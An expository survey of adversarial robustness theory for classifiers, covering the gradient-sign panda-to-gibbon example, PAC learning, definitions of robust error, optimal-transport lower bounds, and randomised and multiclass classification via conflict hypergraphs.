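# The theory of adversarial robustness: optimal transport, randomisation, PAC learning and computational hardness

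## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes. Theorists study how much resistance is possible and how much data and computing time it requires.

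*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) traces the study of adversarial robustness back to work on spam filters. The field grew large after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a barely perceptible perturbation of an image can make a deep neural network misclassify it, and that the same perturbation can make a second network trained on different images misclassify it too.

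The best-known picture in the field comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a photograph up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The change is invisible to a person, but it switched the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, from "panda" to "gibbon" (the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the image with both labels). The direction of each shift is the sign of the derivative of the network's training loss with respect to that pixel, so a single backward pass through the network is enough to compute the whole perturbation.

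Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. With 100,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 7. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about εm√n, or 0.02. Resistance to random noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, and experiments on handwritten digits support this. With ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on inputs with random ±ε noise reduced this only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%, at least against this one-step attack.

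### The formal setting

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, and examples come independently from a distribution D that the learner does not know. A classifier h maps inputs to labels. For each x there is a perturbation set U(x), the inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. Usually it is a ball of radius ε: all images that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel, or all points within Euclidean distance ε. For bit strings it is the set of strings that differ from x in at most r places. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, asks only that U(x) never be empty, and defines the robust error of h as

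R(h) = P over (x, y) from D [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

If U(x) contains x alone, this is the ordinary error.

The attacker acts only after training, so the training sample is clean. The formula depends only on whether a bad z exists, however hard it is to find, so the attacker in effect has complete knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computing time. A guarantee against this attacker holds against every weaker one with the same perturbation set. But an impossibility result that relies only on the existence of z may fail if the attacker has to find z in reasonable time.

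### Learning from a sample

Threshold classifiers on the line are simple enough to check by hand. The classifier h_t outputs + for inputs at or above t and − for inputs below t. Suppose the input is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.9, where the first two points have label − and the last two have label +.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier in a given class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. Once the sample contains all four points, ERM can choose any threshold above 0.4 and no higher than 0.5. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) minimises the number of robust errors instead. It is the idealised form of adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on perturbed inputs. With ε = 0.03, RERM can choose any threshold above 0.43 and no higher than 0.47. With ε = 0.1, no threshold avoids all robust errors, because classifying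 0.4 robustly requires a threshold above 0.5 and classifying 0.5 robustly requires one no higher than 0.4. The best threshold then has robust error 1/4.

The case ε = 0.03 is realisable because some classifier in the class has zero robust error. The agnostic setting does not assume that such a classifier exists, so the learner's target is the lowest robust error in the class, which is 1/4 for ε = 0.1.

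Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning defines precisely what it means to have enough data. A class is PAC learnable if, for every accuracy α and failure probability δ, there is a sample size that guarantees, for every distribution, that the learner's output has error within α of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. Robust PAC learning uses the same definition with robust error in place of ordinary error.

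*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) includes a textbook example of ordinary learning. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 exactly when every bit on some fixed list equals 1. There are 2^100 − 1 of them on 100 bits, and we assume that one is the truth. A conjunction with error above 1% agrees with all m random examples with probability below 0.99^m, which is at most e^(−0.01m). Multiplying this bound by the number of conjunctions bounds the probability that any conjunction with error above 1% agrees with every example. With m = 7,232 examples, that probability is below 5%. So few examples are enough because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of conjunctions.

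Counting classifiers doesn't work for infinite classes such as the thresholds, so the VC dimension, d, is used instead. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never put + on the left and − on the right, so d = 1. Intervals, which output + inside and − outside, can label any two points in every way but cannot label three points +, −, +, so d = 2. Montasser recounts that in ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and ERM then learns it. A finite d does not guarantee that RERM will learn a class robustly.

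ERM and RERM are proper learners, meaning that they always output a member of the class. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of three intervals, which need not be an interval. The dual VC dimension d* is defined like the VC dimension d, but with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged, so that each point labels the classifiers by the outputs they give on it. It is always below 2^(d+1).

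### Three definitions that can disagree

Robust error as defined above compares the output at the perturbed point z with the original label. That is one choice among three. Write c(x) for the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature by what h(z) has to differ from for the attack to count:

- h(x), the classifier's own output before the attack (prediction change);
- c(x), the original label (they call this the corrupted-instance definition, while Gourdeau and colleagues call it constant-in-the-ball);
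- c(z), the true label of the perturbed point (error-region risk, or exact-in-the-ball).

If small perturbations never change the true label, the second and third definitions are equivalent. If the classifier is also correct on all unperturbed inputs, the first is equivalent to them too. Both assumptions are roughly true for photographs when ε is tiny, which is why many papers can use the definitions interchangeably.

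They differ on short bit strings. Suppose the input is three uniformly random bits, the true label is the first bit, and the classifier outputs 1 only on 111. Its ordinary error is 3/8. The attacker may flip at most one bit.

| Input | True label | Output | Can the output change? | Can the output differ from the original label? | Can the attacker reach a misclassified point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
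| 000 | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Risk | | | 4/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |

In the row for 011, flipping the first bit gives 111, which the classifier correctly labels 1, yet this counts as a successful attack under two of the definitions. In the row for 000, flipping the first bit gives 100, which the classifier labels incorrectly, but this does not count as an attack under those two definitions because the output is unchanged and still matches the original label.

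The gap between definitions can be much larger. Diochnos and colleagues ran the standard learning algorithm for conjunctions on 100 bits. It starts from the conjunction of all 100 bits and drops any bit that equals 0 in a positive example. When the true conjunction has 20 or more bits, positive examples are so rare that the sample almost never contains one, and the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The ordinary error averages below 0.01%. An attacker needs about 50 flips on average to change the output, but can reach a misclassified point with flips numbering about half the bits in the true conjunction. For a true conjunction of 20 bits, that is about 10 flips, so the same classifier looks five times as robust under one definition as under another.

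Gourdeau and colleagues prefer to judge a prediction against the true label of the perturbed point, because a perfect classifier can fail under the original-label definition. In their parity example, the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits always changes the true label, so a classifier that is correct on every input has robust error 1 under the original-label definition. However, error-region risk, the measure they prefer, is harder to compute in practice because it requires true labels at points outside the sample, whereas the original-label version needs only the labelled example and the classifier.

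Most work on optimal transport, on random choice among classifiers and on PAC learning measures error against the original label, and "robust error" without a qualifier will mean that. Guarantees for classifiers that average over random noise typically concern prediction change, giving a radius within which the output stays the same. Prediction change is also the only sensible notion for untrained networks, since they have no meaningful accuracy. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study prediction change in convolutional networks (the usual design for images) with random weights, constant depth and smooth activation functions. They prove that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the output, and that for typical inputs with n coordinates the step's length is only of order 1/√n times the input's length.

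Error-region risk is used mainly in work where a perturbation may change the true label. Papers on computational hardness differ in which definition they use, and some use both. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives error-region risk in its introduction but the original-label version in its formal definitions.

### Randomised classifiers

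So far h has been a fixed function. A randomised classifier draws its answer at random for each query, for instance by choosing among several fixed classifiers with set probabilities, or by adding noise to the input first. The attacker knows these probabilities but has to commit to z before the draw. The robust error is the expected error at the worst such z:

R = average over (x, y) from D of [ the largest value, over z in U(x), of P(answer at z ≠ y) ].

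For an ordinary classifier the inner probability is 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The robust error of a randomised classifier depends on whether the attacker chooses a point before or after the random draw. Suppose that U(x) contains two points, a and b, and that one classifier errs only at a and another only at b. Each classifier alone has robust error 1 on this example. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss reduces the robust error to 1/2 if the attacker must choose first, because a and b are each misclassified half the time. If the attacker sees the coin first, the error is 1 again. Repeated attempts also help the attacker: submitting the same point ten times, with a fresh toss each time, produces at least one error with probability 99.9%. The definition allows only one attempt, which suits some applications better than others.

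### Four possible explanations of fragility

With the terms in place, the question of why classifiers are fragile splits up. Bubeck and colleagues list four possibilities:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one needs too much training data.
3. Finding one from limited data is possible in principle but computationally intractable.
4. The right algorithm has not been found yet.

Bubeck and colleagues cite a model by Fawzi and colleagues for the first possibility. In it, a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into images, and every classifier is vulnerable to small changes in the noise. They counter that people seem to classify images robustly, if imperfectly. For the second, they cite Schmidt and colleagues, who describe two Gaussian clouds in n dimensions that a learner can tell apart after one example, although telling them apart robustly takes on the order of √n examples. Bubeck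 and colleagues reply that on the order of n examples are enough for robust classification in that case, which is a real increase but hardly a prohibitive one. Their own theorem supports the third possibility, using an artificial task built for the purpose.

The fourth is the hardest to determine, because the evidence for it is the best results achieved so far. In 2018 the best defence that Bubeck and colleagues knew of had accuracy below 50% under very small perturbations on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, compared with more than 95% without an attacker. Montasser's thesis gives about 66% for the best robust accuracy on the same collection, though the two figures may not refer to the same perturbation size. If the comparison is fair, some of the earlier fragility came from the algorithms, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining fragility does.

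Bubeck and colleagues call the four possibilities mutually exclusive, which is true only when the task, the perturbation set and the level of error that counts as robust are all fixed. If ε is large enough, for example, a perturbation can turn any image of a panda into an image of a gibbon, and the first explanation then holds trivially. A network's robust error can also be the sum of a part that no classifier avoids, a part that more data would remove, and a remainder due to the training method.

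It is still natural to take them in that order, because the number of examples and the computing time needed to find a robust classifier matter only if one exists. Whether one exists depends first of all on how close together inputs with different labels lie in the data distribution.

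## How much robust error does the data distribution force on every classifier?

Suppose one input lies at 1 on the number line and has label −, and another lies at 2 and has label +. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can move both inputs to 1.5. A classifier has to give 1.5 a single label, so it makes a robust error on one of the two inputs. With ε = 0.4, the two perturbation sets don't meet, and a threshold at 1.5 classifies both inputs correctly even under attack.

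Two inputs of opposite classes conflict when their perturbation sets share a point. For balls of radius ε in ordinary space, this happens exactly when the inputs are at most 2ε apart, since the attacker can then move both to the midpoint. But the number of conflicts is not the number of errors, because one input can conflict with several others. Consider eight inputs, again with ε = 0.5:

- label − at 1, 3, 4 and 9;
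- label + at 2, 6, 7 and 8.

There are three conflicts: 1–2, 2–3 and 8–9. A classifier that outputs + from 5 to 8 and − everywhere else makes robust errors only at 2 and 8, because 2 is in both of the first two conflicts. Its robust error is 2/8 = 1/4. No classifier does better, since the conflicts 1–2 and 8–9 share no input and each forces at least one error. Without an attacker, some classifier gets all eight inputs right, so the whole 1/4 is due to the attacker.

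### Couplings and transport cost

For continuous distributions, couplings replace lists of conflicts. Let P₋ and P₊ be the distributions of the inputs in the two classes. A coupling is a joint distribution of a pair (X, X′) in which X has distribution P₋ and X′ has distribution P₊. In the example, each input has probability 1/4 within its class. One coupling draws X and X′ independently, so each of the 16 pairs has probability 1/16. Another gives probability 1/4 to each of the pairs (1, 2), (3, 6), (4, 7) and (9, 8).

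Given a cost c(x, x′) for every pair of points, optimal transport finds the coupling with the smallest average cost. If the cost is the distance between the points, this smallest average is the Wasserstein distance W₁, also called the earth mover's distance because it measures the work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. If the cost is 1 for any two different points and 0 for identical ones, the smallest average is the total variation distance, which determines how well the two distributions can be told apart from a single draw.

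For robust classification, the right cost is 0 when two inputs conflict and 1 when they do not. The optimal transport cost is then

D_ε = the smallest value, over all couplings, of P[ X and X′ are more than 2ε apart ].

The subscript distinguishes it from the data distribution D. In the example, the independent coupling gives 13/16, because three of the 16 pairs conflict. The one-to-one coupling gives 1/2, the smallest possible value.

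D_ε measures how separable the classes are, but it isn't a distance because it violates the triangle inequality. For three point masses at 0, 2ε and 4ε, D_ε is 0 between neighbours and 1 between the outer two.

### The two-class theorem

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two equally likely classes

least robust error = ½ (1 − D_ε).

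Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. The minimum on the left is over all classifiers, subject to some technical conditions. If the classifier has to come from a restricted class, such as networks of a given size, the right-hand side is still a lower bound but may not be attainable. The version by Bhagoji and colleagues also covers perturbation sets that are not balls, in which case the cost is 1 when U(x) and U(x′) are disjoint. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to the classical one for the Bayes error, the lowest ordinary error any classifier can have.

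That the error can't be lower takes only a few lines to prove. Fix any classifier h and any coupling. Whenever X and X′ are at most 2ε apart, some point z belongs to both perturbation sets. If h(z) = −, then h makes a robust error on X′, and if h(z) = +, it makes one on X. Therefore

P[robust error on X] + P[robust error on X′] ≥ P[X and X′ are at most 2ε apart].

X and X′ each follow the distribution of their own class, so the left-hand side is the sum of the two class error rates, which is twice the robust error when the classes are equally likely. The robust error is therefore at least ½(1 − P[X and X′ are more than 2ε apart]) for every coupling, and the coupling that attains D_ε gives the largest such bound.

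The converse requires a classifier that attains the bound. For finitely many inputs, such a classifier exists by a theorem of König and Egerváry about graphs. If a line joins every two inputs that conflict, the largest number of lines with no input in common equals the smallest number of inputs that touch every line. In the example both numbers are 2, and the inputs 2 and 8 touch every line. The other six inputs do not conflict with each other, so a classifier can label all of their perturbation sets correctly and err only at 2 and 8.

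For general distributions, the corresponding tool is Kantorovich duality, which replaces the search for a coupling by a search for two functions f and g. They must satisfy g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for all pairs, and the largest possible difference between the average of g over P₊ and the average of f over P₋ equals the optimal transport cost. When the cost is always 0 or 1, functions with values 0 and 1 are enough, and these amount to sets. The result is Strassen's theorem, on which Pydi and Jog base their proof:

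D_ε = the supremum, over closed sets A, of P₊(A) − P₋(A^2ε),

where A^r is the set of points within distance r of A.

Any such set A gives a classifier that outputs + on A^ε and − elsewhere. If a + input lies in A, its whole ball lies in A^ε, so the classifier makes no robust error on it. The same is true of a − input outside A^2ε, because its ball misses A^ε. The robust error is therefore at most ½(1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A^2ε)]), and a suitable choice of A brings the bracket as close to D_ε as we like. In the example, A consists of the points 6 and 7. It contains half of the + inputs, and no − input lies within distance 1 of it, so the bracket is 1/2.

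One consequence, which Pydi and Jog show for data in a bounded region, is that D_ε = 0 exactly when some coupling of the two classes pairs only points within 2ε of each other. No classifier can then have robust error below 1/2, which a constant classifier already achieves.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the − inputs are normally distributed with mean −1 and the + inputs with mean +1, both with standard deviation 1. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Pydi and Jog show that the minimum robust error is Q(1 − ε) when ε < 1 and 1/2 when ε ≥ 1.

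No classifier can have robust error below Q(1 − ε). Whatever the classifier, an attacker can add ε to every − input and subtract ε from every + input. The classifier must then separate two normal distributions with means −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε, whose Bayes error is Q(1 − ε). A threshold at 0 attains this bound. It makes a robust error on a − input exactly when that input is above −ε, which has probability Q(1 − ε), and the + class is symmetric.

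| ε | D_ε | Least robust error | Robust error of the threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.547 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.197 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.691 |

With ε = 0.5, a − input and a + input conflict if they are at most 1 apart. The optimal coupling shifts the − inputs by 1. After that shift, 61.7% of P₋ fits under the density of P₊, and the remaining 38.3% can be paired with the rest of P₊ in any way without changing the cost. Shifting every − input by 2 turns P₋ exactly into P₊, but every pair is then 2 apart, so none of them conflict and the cost is 1, the highest possible.

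In this example, symmetry makes the same threshold best with and without an attacker, until ε reaches 1. Suppose instead that both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier assigns inputs between −1.36 and 1.36 to the narrow class and everything else to the wide one, with error 0.339. Under an attack with ε = 0.5, Pydi and Jog's formula gives best boundaries of ±2.35, with robust error 0.455. Keeping the old boundaries would give a robust error of 0.519, which is worse than a constant classifier.

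Many weak features can also make the most accurate classifier differ from the most robust one. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of Gaussian classes with a common covariance in any number of dimensions, for attackers that include those with a limit on the change to each coordinate. Take 101 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1. The class means are ±1 in one coordinate and ±0.1 in each of the other 100, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.1. The attack can reduce the means to ±0.9 in the strong coordinate and 0 in the others, so the least robust error is Q(0.9) = 0.184, achieved by a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate. The most accurate classifier also uses the weak coordinates, which together carry as much information as the strong one. This lowers the ordinary error from 0.159 to 0.079 but raises the robust error to 0.262, because the attacker's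 100 small changes add up, as in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues.

### Computing the bound by matching

For a sample with k inputs per class, the theorem gives an algorithm. It links each − input to every + input within distance 2ε, then finds a largest matching, which is a largest set of links in which no two share an input. If the matching has M links, then D_ε = 1 − M/k and the least robust error on the sample is M/(2k). Bhagoji and colleagues run this with a standard assignment routine on 2,000 images from each of two classes.

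Picking lines one at a time can give too small a value of M. Take the eight inputs from before with ε = 1, so that inputs up to 2 apart conflict. There are now six lines: 1–2, 3–2, 4–2, 4–6, 9–7 and 9–8. Picking 4–2 and then 9–8 leaves no further line free, so M appears to be 2. Replacing 4–2 with 1–2 and 4–6 gives M = 3, so the least robust error is 3/8. A threshold at 4.5 achieves it, with robust errors at 2, 4 and 9. At ε = 1.5 all eight inputs can be matched, so no classifier has a lower robust error than a constant one. Matching algorithms search systematically for such replacements. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) describes a similar method, adapted from a two-sample test by Harel and Mannor, and a linear program for inputs with unequal weights.

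### From a sample to the population

The matching gives the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve on the 2k sampled inputs. On average, this value underestimates the lowest robust error achievable on the population, because the best classifier for the population has, on average, the same robust error on a sample as on the population, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample.

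The gap can be very large. With ε = 0 and continuous data, no two sampled inputs coincide, so the matching is empty and gives 0, while the true value for the two Gaussian classes is 0.159. High dimension has the same effect even when ε is positive. For example, suppose two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions have standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and means 2 apart, and an attacker can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The lowest possible robust error is still 0.309, as in one dimension. But two independent draws from opposite classes are typically about 45 apart, so a sample of any realistic size contains no conflicts and the matching gives 0.

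A large sample value is much more informative than a small one. Replacing one input changes the matching by at most one line and the value by at most 1/n, where n = 2k. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the sample value exceeds the population value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 2,000 inputs per class and t = 0.02, this is about 4%. It is much harder to tell how far the sample value falls short of the population value. Dohmatob cites a result of Harel and Mannor that the number of samples needed to estimate the transport cost grows exponentially with the dimension.

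In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (22 September 2026), Kim and Kwon prove central limit theorems for this kind of estimate, giving the normal distribution that its random fluctuations approach as n grows. They replace the attacker's hard limit ε with a cost that rises smoothly with distance. The attacker can move an input any distance, but the cost is subtracted from the error it causes. With cost (distance/ε)², a matched pair of opposite inputs counts fully if the two coincide, by half if they are ε apart, and not at all from about 1.41ε on. Under the hard limit, a pair counts fully up to 2ε apart and not at all beyond that, so the lowest possible robust error can jump. For example, two opposite inputs exactly 2ε apart force an error of 1/2, but moving them any further apart lowers it to 0. Kim and Kwon give an example with three classes in which an arbitrarily small shift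 lowers the error from 2/3 to 1/3. Their theorems therefore do not cover the ε-ball attacker, although their costs can approximate it.

For the smooth attacker, Kim and Kwon show that the sample value is roughly normally distributed around its expected value, with standard deviation σ/√n. Here σ is the standard deviation of the optimal dual function, the analogue of f and g above, at a random example. That function takes values between 0 and 1, so σ is at most 1/2. With n = 4,000, the standard deviation of the sample value is therefore at most about 0.008, whatever the dimension. The theorem requires the optimal dual function to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes that have densities and connected supports, provided the optimal coupling leaves some inputs unmatched.

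That error bar is centred on the expected sample value, which may be far from the population value. Kim and Kwon's other theorem gives an error bar centred on a population value, but only after fixed random noise is added to the inputs in both the sample and the population. This removes the bias, but the result then applies to the noisy data instead of the original data. Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample performs on the population than the best classifier for the population. In three or more dimensions this bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many examples. If the data occupy a bounded region of lower effective dimension, the rate depends roughly on that dimension instead.

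### Bounds from tails and moments

Dohmatob's own bounds require much less knowledge of the distributions. Suppose that the two classes have centres at distance Δ, and that in each class an input is more than t away from its centre with probability at most a(t). Draw X and X′ independently. If both lie within ε − Δ/2 of their centres, the triangle inequality puts them at most 2ε apart, so they conflict. Hence D_ε is at most 2a(ε − Δ/2), and

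least robust error ≥ ½ − a(ε − Δ/2).

Dohmatob's published bound counts only pairs within ε of each other, whereas the exact theorem counts pairs within 2ε. The published bound is still valid, but it needs an ε twice as large to reach the same conclusion. A companion bound uses only the distance Δ between the class centres and the mean squared distance s² of inputs from their own class centre, averaged over the two classes. With the 2ε threshold, this bound is ½(1 − s²/(ε − Δ/2)²).

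These bounds are loose. For the Gaussian classes with means at ±1 and ε = 2, the tail bound gives 0.183, while the exact value is 0.5 for every ε ≥ 1. Pydi and Jog, and independently Dohmatob, also derive a bound from the Wasserstein distance. Pydi and Jog's form is ½(1 − W₁/(2ε)), and there is a similar version for higher powers of the distance. In the Gaussian example W₁ = 2, so this bound is zero or negative for every ε up to 1, and beyond that the constant classifier is already known to be optimal.

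Dohmatob uses the transport formulas to suggest replacing adversarial training with ordinary training on data that an optimal attack has already moved. The Gaussian example with ε = 1.5 shows why this may not produce a robust classifier. An optimal attack makes the two classes coincide, so every classifier has error 1/2 on the moved data. Ordinary training on that data therefore does not favour a constant classifier, whose robust error is 1/2, over the threshold at 0, whose robust error is 0.691.

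The tail and moment bounds show that robust error can be unavoidable even when some classifier makes no ordinary errors. Many earlier results derived adversarial examples from the ordinary errors of a particular classifier. However, the bounds take effect only when ε exceeds half the distance between the class centres by a margin that depends on the spread of the classes. With 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates and a limit on the change to each coordinate, Dohmatob's estimate of the tails requires a margin of about four standard deviations. Perturbations of that size are much larger than the change of 0.007 per pixel that led a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon.

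## What changes with more than two classes or other losses?

With two classes, every conflict is between two inputs, and the lowest possible robust error is determined by the best way of pairing inputs from opposite classes. With three or more classes, one point can lie in the perturbation sets of one input from each of several classes. A classifier that gives this point a single label makes a robust error on all but at most one of those inputs. A list of conflicting pairs doesn't show whether such a point exists, because three perturbation sets can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

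### Three points in a triangle

Suppose that three equally likely inputs u, v and w, one from each of three classes, form an equilateral triangle with side 1.8ε. The balls of radius ε around any two of them overlap, but no point lies in all three balls, because even the centre of the triangle is 1.8ε/√3 ≈ 1.04ε from each corner.

A deterministic classifier can be robust on only one of the three inputs, because any two of them conflict. Its robust error is therefore at least 2/3, and a constant classifier achieves exactly 2/3.

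A randomised classifier can do better. It picks one of the two labels with a fair coin toss where two balls overlap, and outputs the ball's label where a point lies in only one. The attacker must choose a point before the toss, so each input is misclassified with probability at most 1/2.

No classifier has robust error below 1/2. An attacker can move each input to the midpoint of one of its two adjacent sides, chosen by a fair coin. An input at a midpoint is then equally likely to have come from either of two classes, so any answer there is wrong at least half the time.

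If the triangle is small enough for all three balls to share a point, flipping a coin no longer helps. The attacker moves every input to that point, where the three classes are equally likely and any answer is wrong at least 2/3 of the time.

| Side of the triangle | Which balls meet | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.73ε | all three | 2/3 | 2/3 |
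| from 1.73ε to 2ε | each pair, but not all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| above 2ε | none | 0 | 0 |

### The conflict hypergraph

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, turn this reasoning into a method for any finite set of examples. They build a conflict hypergraph, a graph whose edges, called hyperedges, can join more than two examples. A set of examples forms a hyperedge if they all belong to different classes and their perturbation sets all have a point in common. Each single example is also a hyperedge.

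Let p_v be the probability of example v, and let q_v be the probability that a randomised classifier answers correctly at the worst point of v's perturbation set. The least robust error is 1 minus the value of this linear programme:

maximise the sum of p_v q_v over all examples v,
subject to q_v ≥ 0, and to the q_v in each hyperedge adding up to at most 1.

Every classifier satisfies the constraints, because at a point shared by all the perturbation sets in a hyperedge, the probabilities of the different labels add up to at most 1, and each q_v is at most the probability of v's label there. Conversely, any values that satisfy the constraints come from some classifier. At each point z, this classifier gives each class the largest q_v among the class's examples whose perturbation sets contain z. The examples that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the values add up to at most 1, and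 the classifier can divide any remaining probability among the classes arbitrarily.

For the triangle with side 1.8ε, the constraints are q_u + q_v ≤ 1, q_u + q_w ≤ 1 and q_v + q_w ≤ 1. Adding them shows that the average of the three values is at most 1/2. A deterministic classifier can only use the values 0 and 1, so at most one of the three can be 1. If all three balls share a point, the constraint q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1 also applies and lowers the best average to 1/3.

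With unequal probabilities, the best accuracy under attack is the largest of p_u, p_v, p_w and 1/2 when the balls meet only in pairs, and the largest of p_u, p_v and p_w when all three meet. (Dai and colleagues report these maxima as the error, but under their own linear programme they are the accuracy.) For probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the lowest robust error is 0.5 when the balls meet only in pairs and 0.6 when all three meet. If one input has probability 0.6, the lowest robust error is 0.4 in both cases, and a constant classifier is optimal.

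This gap between deterministic and randomised classifiers never occurs with two classes. Their conflict graph has lines only between one class and the other, so by the König–Egerváry theorem the linear programme always has an optimal solution with every q_v equal to 0 or 1.

The gap also depends on how the attacker measures distance. If the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount, the perturbation sets are boxes, and boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point. Three mutually conflicting images therefore force an error of 2/3, even for a randomised classifier. Randomisation can still help with longer cycles. If five equally likely examples form a ring in which only neighbours conflict, the best deterministic classifier has a robust error of 3/5 and the best randomised classifier has 1/2.

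The dual of this linear programme describes the attacker. It assigns each hyperedge a weight and minimises the total weight, subject to the hyperedges containing any example v having total weight at least p_v. The attacker picks a shared point for each hyperedge and moves examples there in proportion to the weights. In the triangle with side 1.8ε, each side gets weight 1/6, for a total of 1/2. If an example's hyperedges have more weight than it needs in some optimal solution of the dual, then q_v = 0 for every optimal classifier, meaning that the classifier has no robust accuracy on that example.

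### Transport between several classes

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, approach the problem from the attacker's side, and their results also cover continuous distributions. Let μ_i be the part of the data distribution that belongs to class i, so that its total mass is the probability of that class. The attacker moves each μ_i to some new position μ̃_i. The classifier's best response at each location is to choose the class with the most mass there. Its accuracy is therefore the total mass of λ, the smallest measure that is at least as large as every μ̃_i. The attacker's problem is to

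minimise the mass of λ plus the cost of moving every μ_i to μ̃_i, subject to λ ≥ μ̃_i for every class i.

The ε-ball attacker can move inputs by up to ε without penalty but no further, so the lowest robust error is 1 minus this minimum. In the triangle with side 1.8ε, the attacker sends mass 1/6 from each corner to each of the two nearest midpoints. Every midpoint then holds mass 1/6 from each of two classes, so λ has total mass 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 and the error is 1/2. The attacker has to split the mass to achieve this, because moving each input whole can bring only two of them together, which leaves λ with mass 2/3 and forces an error of only 1/3.

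García Trillos and colleagues prove that, with K classes, the attacker only needs to bring together groups of at most K points, each from a different class. A group's cost is its mass multiplied by the sum of 1 and the cost of moving its points to the best meeting place. For the ε-ball attacker and finite data, choosing the groups with the lowest total cost is the dual of Dai and colleagues' linear programme.

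Forming the largest possible groups first isn't always best. For example, consider six equally likely points, three of which (a, b and c) are from different classes and have balls that share a point. Each of these three also conflicts with a different outer point of another class, and the outer points have no other conflicts. Grouping a, b and c leaves the three outer points on their own, so there are four groups and the error is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. Pairing each of a, b and c with its outer point gives three groups and an error of 1/2.

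The main theorem expresses the choice of groups as a single multimarginal optimal transport problem, which couples more than two distributions. Here they are K copies of the same distribution, which is half data and half a placeholder that fills the empty places in groups of fewer than K points. The cost of a K-tuple is the value of the attacker's problem for the points in it, each with mass 1/K. The smallest average cost is half the best accuracy under attack. In the triangle, one optimal coupling draws u, v and w in random order with probability 1/2 and three placeholders otherwise. The triple has cost 1/2 and the placeholders have cost 0, so the average is 1/4, which is half the best accuracy of 1/2.

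Kim and Kwon base their central limit theorems on this formulation. The theorems require uniqueness, which Kim and Kwon have to assume when there are more than two classes.

### Computing the bounds

The number of possible groups grows very quickly. With 50 examples in each of four classes, there are 51⁴ − 1, or about 6.8 million, and with 100 examples in each of ten classes, there are about 10²⁰. Only groups whose perturbation sets share a point matter, but finding them can itself take a lot of computation.

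The simplest remedy is to ignore groups of more than m examples. For m = 2, this reduces the 6.8 million groups to 15,200. Dropping constraints can only raise the accuracy that the linear programme allows, so the result is still a lower bound on robust error, though it may be below the true minimum. Dai and colleagues show that this bound is the exact minimum error in a game that is easier for the classifier, because the attacker must also give it a list of m labels that includes the correct one.

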